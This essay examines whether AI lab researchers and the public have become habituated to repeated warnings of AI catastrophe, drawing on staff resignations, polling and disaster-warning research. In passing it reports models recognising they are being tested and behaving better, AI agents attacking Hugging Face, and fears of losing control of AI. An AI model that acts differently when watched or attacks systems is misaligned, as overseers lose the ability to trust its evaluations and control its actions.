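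Vaughan described NASA lowering its standard for the O-rings as the damage accumulated, whereas Robinson describes a standard that stayed roughly the same while the systems became more dangerous. The result could be just as bad, because the same precautions are less adequate against twice the risk, but it can happen without anyone ceasing to notice the danger. Robinson blamed "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, which OpenAI's staff could have had from the company's first day.

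Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, came closer to describing normalization. Replying to the essay, he said he regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment" because it had given people permission to be sloppy, and that companies were releasing products with flaws they knew about. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" answered that the practice had been a massive success, and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have found this out through iterative deployment.

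Neither of them said which flaws the companies had known about. If OpenAI released a model with a known flaw, saw no harm and then tolerated a worse flaw in the next model, it was repeating what NASA did. If the flaws were minor and OpenAI fixed them, Brundage's complaint is mostly about untidiness. The safety reports on Robinson's 12 launches would be a good place to check first.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Robinson's complaint was mainly about the lack of redundancy, and a company can stop promptly after every failure and still lack the extra layers that would have prevented it. OpenAI came closer to answering that complaint when it said, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it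 was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), called the criticism substantial and correct. He thought safety practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough.

Robinson himself became more worried over time. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reports that he joined in 2023 sceptical of both AI triumphalism and AI doom, but after three years could no longer dismiss the arguments for catastrophe. He told NPR that he worried most about losing control of AI, though he thought that was still a little way off. The thezvi newsletter, by contrast, describes his worries as mundane.

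The Talking Points Memo article also suggests that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. If this happened to Robinson, it made him more alarmed, whereas Carol Cohn grew calmer as she learned to talk like a nuclear strategist.

### Coxon's growing fear

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached far more people than Robinson's essay. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026.

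Coxon became more afraid during those three years. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) discusses interviews that New York Magazine conducted with him and seven other people who had left AI laboratories. Coxon said that the job had at first felt like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. By the end, he thought he might be really frightened of the next models the company would train, and certainly of the ones after those.

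This is the reverse of habituation, but it doesn't show that hearing stated catastrophe odds kept him alert. He was frightened by the abilities he expected the next models to have, including the ability to do research without human direction. A researcher could be bored with the phrase "10% chance of extinction" and still be alarmed by what he sees in his own work.

In his resignation thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, Coxon also explained why his colleagues kept building. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Neither account describes numbing, since people who never took in the danger have no reaction to it that could fade, and Coxon's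 description of Anthropic fits reasoned acceptance, with some constraint.

Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, those leaders are not numb, and their private fear is also evidence against the theory that they exaggerate the danger to attract attention. But Coxon did not name them, and people may sound more frightened than they are when they talk to a frightened colleague. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejected the label of whistleblower because he had revealed no secrets and had only repeated in public what researchers say to one another.

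Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic, his former employer, compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This admission makes him more credible because it weakens his case, but four months is a short time in which to see standards slip. He also feared that Anthropic would have to cut corners as the pressure grew.

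Mint's article contains one hint of habituation. Coxon said that behaviour that once seemed like science fiction, such as a model recognizing that it was being tested, had become a routine part of the work. "Routine" could mean that the behaviour is frequent or that it no longer worries anyone. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, so researchers ought to discount the result. To find out whether they have grown numb, one would have to check whether they still discount such results as heavily as they did at first.

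Some readers of Robinson's essay suspected that people who resign can act on their conscience only because they have already made enough money, and wanted them to disclose how much stock they had sold. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Even a rich former employee isn't necessarily a worse witness than a current one, who still has a salary to protect.

### Sharma and the departures of 2024

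Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organization, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, a blog post by armageddonprose that is hostile to Sharma, reproduces the passage.

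Sharma came closer than the others who resigned to admitting that his own standards had slipped. But he gave no example of a decision that went wrong, and people can be under constant pressure without giving in to it. He also thought AI was only one of a series of connected crises that put the world in peril, and he planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). About two weeks after he resigned, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but Sharma did not connect the two events.

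The best-known complaint about slipping standards dates from May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned as co-lead of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He said that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He was comparing OpenAI with its own past, as a claim about normalization must. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but reporters later heard that the team never received it. An unmet promise is better evidence than a general impression of decline. It doesn't show that managers had grown numb to the risk, however, because they could have known exactly what they were giving up when they assigned the computers to products.

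William Saunders, who had worked on the same team, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. This would resemble the O-ring history if managers knew about the weakness and came to accept it, but much less if they were slow to find or fix it. Saunders also compared OpenAI to the Titanic, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*

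Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly once AI reached human level. That is a judgment about the company's future conduct, so it is weak evidence of numbing. But his departure also revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it if they wanted to keep their shares. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. The practice dated back to at least 2019, so people who left before 2024 may have kept quiet about slipping standards for financial reasons.

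Some of the other departures that news reports often list alongside these have nothing to do with numbing. Zoë Hitzig and Alex Turner left after their employers went ahead with decisions they clearly opposed. Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Turner left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon that, in his view, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he had first organized a petition of more than 250 employees and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative.

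No one in this group says they used to be afraid and then stopped. But people who resign in protest are the least likely to say so, because someone whose fear has faded has less reason to leave and may not have noticed the change. Even many more resignation letters like Coxon's would therefore be weak evidence of how the people who stayed feel.

### Why worried people stay

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the day after Coxon resigned, but kept his own job. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to solve it. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about AI that builds better AI, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

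Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes such people as trapped rather than hypocritical, because they believe that if they stop, the least worried company will take the lead. This may well be Hubinger's reason for continuing, but his post did not give one. He announced that his employer has no plan, so he has plainly not stopped noticing the problem. Whether he acts on it is a separate matter, and it would help to know what result would make him refuse to continue.

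Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, published an essay explaining his decision when he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on the character of its AI model, Claude. In it, he gave companies like Anthropic a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and he did not think Anthropic was immune to the pressures of the AI race. He held these odds before his first day, so years of hearing them at the company can't explain his willingness to work there. If he writes another essay in 2030, readers can use this one as a baseline.

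Besides the benefits and the race, NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives another common reason for carrying on, which is that researchers need to have dangerous AI in front of them to learn how to make it safe. This is a good argument for building a dangerous model to study, but a poor one for selling it or building the next one before the study is finished. People who stay to study the danger should therefore be among those who most want to slow down.

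Some senior people at OpenAI did become keener on that in September. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He thought the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against rogue agents, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, posted a few hours before Coxon resigned that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast.

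A worry that someone has for the first time can't have worn off yet. But Clark's post also suggests that a senior researcher could go until 2026 without wondering about the pace, even though the chief executive of the company they worked for had signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023. Coxon's remark about people at OpenAI who had not internalized the stakes would explain this better than numbing would.

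Sam Altman's remarks are harder to interpret. On a podcast in 2025 he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, and described the moment when scientists look at their creation and ask "what have we done?" He added, "Maybe it's great, maybe it's bad", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he said reading the incident report felt like "sci-fi". He could be troubled by the danger or find it rather thrilling. Chief executives also choose their words for an audience, so a few quotations are very weak evidence of what any of them feels.

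The best evidence against general numbness among staff comes from people who did not resign. NDTV reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for a slowdown. The letter is more informative than private expressions of dread because it asked for action.

Still, the people who sign such a letter are the ones most likely to be worried. Those who didn't sign might be numb, or they might disagree, fear for their jobs or never have seen it. The letter shows that not everyone has grown numb, but it can't show what most people feel. It is also easier for an employee to call for the whole industry to slow down than to refuse to work on tomorrow's training run.

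### How departures can look like numbing

Altman explained the departures of OpenAI's safety researchers by telling The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If he is right, OpenAI's staff have been sorting themselves by outlook, as the weapons scientists may have done.

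Departures can look like numbing, because a laboratory's average worry falls when its most worried employees leave. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees whose worry about catastrophe is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. Each year the most worried tenth leave, nobody joins, and nobody's feelings change. After one year the scores run from 0 to 90 and average 45. After five years they run from 0 to 59 and average 29.5.

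Now suppose nobody leaves and each person's worry fades by a tenth every year. After five years the scores again run from 0 to 59 and average 29.5. In both cases the average after *n* years is 50 × 0.9ⁿ. An anonymous annual survey would find the same average and the same spread, so it could not show whether the staff had grown numb or the worried staff had left.

In this example, a researcher could tell the two cases apart by the size of the workforce, since 590 people remain in one and 1,000 in the other. But real laboratories hire constantly. If this one replaced each year's leavers with recruits as varied as its original staff, the average after five years would be about 34, which a researcher could easily mistake for slightly slower numbing.

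Hiring can also push the average up. According to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*, some people at AI companies build AI because they fear what would happen without them, and the rest would rather build it than do anything else. Worried people like Carlsmith keep joining, often at Anthropic. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, and Leike also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Such moves might explain much of the difference Coxon saw between the two companies, since each worried person who moves lowers the average level of worry at OpenAI and raises it at Anthropic.

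Not all worried people leave by choice. At the start of October the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI, which said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thought the reasons the three said they were given were probably pretexts. He noted that, according to later reporting, the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. Whatever the true reason, colleagues who watched this happen may have decided to keep their worries to themselves, which would make them look calm while they were still worried.

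### What a staff survey would have to ask

No laboratory seems to have published a survey that distinguishes employees growing numb from worried employees leaving. Such a survey would have to ask the same people the same questions every year. Suppose a laboratory's average worry score falls from 50 to 45 in a year when 100 of its 1,000 employees leave and nobody joins. If the 900 who stayed had averaged 46 the year before, departures account for four of the five points, and only the remaining point reflects people becoming less worried.

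That point could still come from a change of mind, so the survey would need to ask separately what odds people give of catastrophe within ten years, how often the thought of it bothered them in the past month, and when they last objected to a decision on safety grounds. It should also ask whether there was anything to object to, because people would object less often if their laboratory had become more careful.

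Employees would answer honestly only if they trusted whoever could link their answers to their names. After the dismissals at OpenAI, few would trust their employer with that information. An outside body would have to hold the names and give the laboratory only totals.

Surveying people often enough would also show how their fear changes just before they leave. Unlike the worried employees in the example, Coxon was not worried from the start, and his friends had not thought him especially likely to leave the industry for ethical reasons. If most people who quit are like him, the laboratory loses those whose fear is growing, whatever it was when they arrived, and keeps those whose fear stayed level or faded. A survey of only those who stayed would then make numbing look more common than it is.

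## How audiences respond to repeated warnings

The public is easier to survey than laboratory staff, because laboratories can refuse to let outsiders question their employees. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and extinction since 2023. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not distract people from the harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions.

The researchers registered their plans for the three online experiments in advance, so they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. For comparison, other participants read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits. Overall, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

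Each person read the headlines in one sitting, so the experiments can't show how people react to their fiftieth. They are evidence only against complete numbness, since most participants had probably seen extinction warnings before and another one could still worry them. To test habituation, the researchers would have to send some people a catastrophe headline every week for six months, send others none, and then compare how both groups respond to the same new warning.

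### Concern about extinction since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", starting with 20,810 adults in April 2023. Later results appear in YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs (a trade publication that reported the 2024 survey) and YouGov (2025).

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
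|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

If people were habituating, their concern would fall as they kept hearing the warnings, and each new burst of warnings would move them less than the last. The readings up to 2024 fit this quite well. Concern fell by ten points while Americans were hearing more about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share who had heard or read "a lot" about it rose from 33% in August 2023 to 40% a year later. But by June 2025 this share had reached 47% and concern about extinction had risen too, which simple habituation doesn't predict.

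Neither the fall nor the rise is well established. The 2023 figures come from short polls of one to three questions and the later figures from long surveys about AI, so part of the fall may reflect the change in survey type. The rise between March and June 2025 was six points. If both polls had a margin of error of about four points, as YouGov reports for June, the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points, so the rise barely exceeds it.

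The wording of the question also makes numbing hard to detect. A person might answer "not very concerned" because he thinks extinction is unlikely, or because he thinks it quite likely but has grown numb to it. To tell these apart, YouGov would also have to ask respondents how likely they think extinction is.

On other repeated questions, worry has mostly risen or held steady. The share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and YouGov (2026) found it at 46% the following spring. In that spring survey, 47% said they were concerned about advances in AI and only 11% said they were indifferent. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, close to what Pew had found in 2023.

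Warnings about jobs are a useful comparison because people have heard at least as many of them. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Yet in five YouGov surveys from July 2023 to spring 2026, only between 34% and 36% of workers worried about losing their own job or hours. The share seems to have been lower in the late 2024 survey, when 72% said they were not concerned, but it later returned to that range. Three years of warnings apparently did not numb these workers or convince more of them that they were personally at risk.

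In the 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Habituation would produce the opposite pattern, but worried people may also read more about AI. Weekly users of AI tools were more optimistic than other Americans about its effect on society, but optimistic people may also be more willing to use it.

Average concern could stay steady while individuals grow numb. Suppose 60% of people worry in the first year they hear the warnings and 40% in the second, after which they stop following the subject and newcomers replace them. With equal numbers in their first and second years, every poll of this audience would find 50% concerned. Pollsters can detect the individual decline by interviewing the same people again. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of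 whom it had already interviewed in February or March. A panel like this would reveal far more about habituation than another fresh sample if its members answered YouGov's question every few months and also gave odds.

### After the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Americans heard about Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's call for a slowdown within a few days. If three years of such warnings had numbed the public, we would expect a weak reaction.

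YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares opinion that month with opinion in 2023. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. Because the comparison covers three years, it can't isolate the effect of the September warnings, but liberals had not grown used to the idea.

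Cues from politicians seem to explain the conservatives' flat line better than numbness does. Both sides had lived through the same warnings, and it is hard to see why habituation would affect only one of them. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that in September President Trump rejected a ban on superintelligence because he wanted America to lead the AI race, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) likewise reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

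The party gap shrinks when pollsters ask about the odds. In a Politico poll from 13–15 September, which The Blaze reported, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. That first share was 17% among voters on both the right and the left. So conservatives and liberals may differ more in how willing they are to call themselves concerned about a catastrophe than in how likely they think one is.

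Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This figure can't be compared directly with YouGov's 43% from the year before, because "could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end of the human race".

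In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives. 53% said more harm, little changed from March. Because the question was about daily life, someone could take warnings of extinction very seriously and still give the same answer, so the steady result is weak evidence of numbness. In Britain, worry was growing after the same warnings, judging by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

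### Believing it and ranking it low

The best evidence for public numbness comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the survey, 27% said that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues.

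Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter thought it an important issue. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and with rounding the two groups are too close to tell apart.

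This mismatch between belief and response defines numbing, but "don't care" goes too far. A voter might care about AI but rank it third because they have rent to pay. Others may have ticked "likely" without much thought, or expected extinction long after their own deaths. As with psychophysical numbing, they may never have felt anything about it, in which case repeated warnings haven't dulled their feelings. The Argument would need to repeat its questions, preferably to the same voters, to find out whether the gap is growing.

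Some voters may also have weighed the danger and accepted it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reported, from a YouGov survey of 16–18 September, that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries, so very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Laboratory leaders give much the same reasons for carrying on. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. That much support for a pause suggests that the public has not stopped responding to warnings.

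### False alarms, fear and fatigue

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them useful for studying the "cry wolf" effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compares parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck, the paper finds that expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

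JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) came to the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* They surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found that people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted how its residents said they responded to warnings.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which don't depend on self-reports, but they had to infer that people had ignored the warnings. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, and people may say they take shelter when they really go out to look at the sky. An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that residents of counties with more false alarms took less protective action, although they couldn't accurately say how often the alarms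 were false. Like the students who grew careless in the app store experiment, people may therefore learn from false alarms without noticing.

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in what counts as a false alarm. A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and then everyone knows whether a tornado came. If a leader correctly gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, there is still a 90% chance that none will happen and the forecast will look like a false alarm. Warnings with short deadlines are more vulnerable to this misreading. If AI agents haven't seized the internet by late 2027, many people will treat Amodei's warning about it as a false alarm, even though he said only that it might happen, and some will trust his 25% estimate less as a result.

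People also respond better to a warning when they can do something about it. Melanie Tannenbaum, Justin Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined studies of more than 27,000 people who had seen frightening messages, mostly about health. The messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. The effect was larger when the message assured people that they could do what it recommended, and when they had to act only once. The researchers found no conditions in which frightening people backfired.

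The warning "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" comes with no recommended action. A smoker can book an appointment to get help quitting, but a citizen who fears extinction can do little beyond voting or writing to a representative, and neither will obviously help. On this evidence, recommending an action would probably make the warning more effective than stating the probability more precisely would. The lack of an action would also help explain some apparent numbness, since people who see nothing to do have less reason to keep thinking about the danger.

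Climate change is a closer comparison to AI because the warnings have gone on for decades and no individual can remove the danger. Skurka, Myrick and Yang (2023), in *Fanning the flames or burning out?*, noted that most experiments had shown people a threatening climate message only once. They ran two experiments in which people read such messages several days in a row, one of them lasting three days. Fear sometimes grew with repetition, according to Penn State, their university. In the other experiment, people also became more confident that something could be done, which surprised Skurka because the stories offered no solutions. BIV, a Canadian business publication, quoted the researchers' conclusion that repeated stories were "unlikely to lead to apathy".

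This is the most direct experimental evidence on repeated catastrophe warnings, and it goes against habituation. But it covers only several days, and the decline in the app store experiment took weeks to become obvious. Climate stories also describe a new flood or heatwave each time, whereas a leader who repeats "10%" gives the audience no new information.

### Journalists and legislators

Journalists have to look for what is new, so they would respond less to a repeated number even if they were as worried as ever. In 2026 they often reported the odds only when there was an event to report, such as Coxon's resignation. But in July some ran new headlines about Musk's old estimate, which doesn't suggest fatigue. A researcher could measure fatigue by counting how many outlets reported each statement by one person who had repeated the same odds many times. The researcher would have to adjust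 for how much other news there was that week.

Congress has done little about extinction risk, but it never did much, so its inaction doesn't show that legislators have grown numb. At a forum in September with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, with whom he agrees on almost nothing else, Sanders said that Congress, under both parties, "has been asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That week Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. Some legislators were responding more strongly after three years of warnings, and those who did nothing may have had reasons other than numbness, such as the president's opposition or the hope of beating China. Votes on the same bill before and after a major incident would be better evidence than speeches.

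### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people dismiss an AI leader's stated odds of catastrophe as advertising. Brian Merchant (2023) made this case in a Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*. On this view, a product that could end the world must be very powerful, so a business may want to own it before its competitors do. In October 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Frightened legislators might then pass rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

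The usual reply is that these leaders have asked for limits on themselves, which ordinary advertisers don't do. Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models. According to The Blaze, he, Amodei and Musk agreed in September 2026 that it was time to pace AI development.

This reply is weaker against Ng than it sounds, because he would expect a large company to request licensing. Altman also told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. The strength of the reply depends on which companies the proposed limit would hurt. Licensing fees and paperwork hurt a small company most, while a cap on the largest training runs would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most and barely affect a start-up. A general slowdown is somewhere in between, since the leading companies would give up growth but might keep their lead. Amodei's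 call for a slowdown is therefore fairly good evidence against Merchant's view but only modest evidence against Ng's.

Neither view explains the people who warn about AI but have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Coxon gave up his unvested shares. Proponents of the marketing theory also have to say who the customers are. If the warnings were meant to win over the public, they have failed, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Investors may have reacted differently.

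Even a listener who is sure that the warnings are marketing should not conclude that AI is safe. Suppose he thought there was a 10% chance that AI was seriously dangerous before he heard a chief executive say so, and he believes the executive would have said it whether or not it was true. He has then learned nothing about the danger and should stay at 10%. If he instead thinks the executive was certain to warn of a real danger but only half as likely to warn of an imaginary one, he should move up to about 18%. Hearing the same executive repeat the warning should move him hardly any further, because the motives behind it are the same. It can therefore be reasonable for him to respond less to each repetition, as long as he keeps the estimate that the evidence supports.

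### Distrust of the speaker

People who distrust AI leaders and people who have grown numb to warnings may both show little reaction to a stated 10% chance of catastrophe. Distrustful people have discounted the number, perhaps on first hearing it, and might take it seriously from someone else. Numb people still accept the number but no longer feel or do much about it, whoever says it.

Distrust of the forecaster, rather than a fading fear of the hazard, can explain some of what looks like habituation to false alarms. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less inclined to take shelter in a hypothetical warning.

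Unlike a weather forecaster, an AI chief executive runs the thing he is warning about. People who distrust a forecaster take the danger less seriously, but a dangerous machine seems more dangerous to people who distrust its operator. The residents near British nuclear stations, for example, were calm partly because they trusted the people in charge. Americans who distrust AI leaders could therefore dismiss their warnings as hype or worry more because such people are building AI.

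Quinnipiac's figures suggest that many people who distrust the leaders do worry. If 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival and 74% have little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% must be in both groups. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, as one would expect if people take the danger seriously and don't want the companies to judge it.

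An experiment could separate distrust from numbness by varying both who gives a warning and how often people hear it. Participants would receive the same 10% estimate from a laboratory's chief executive, a scientist with no stake in the industry or a government agency. Half of each group would hear it once and half every week for several months. The researchers would then ask everyone what odds they believed, how the danger made them feel and whether they would sign a petition for safety testing. If distrust is the problem, the chief executive's audience will state lower odds from the start. If people are growing numb, those who heard the estimate weekly will state the same odds as those who heard it once but sign less often, even when the warning came from the scientist.
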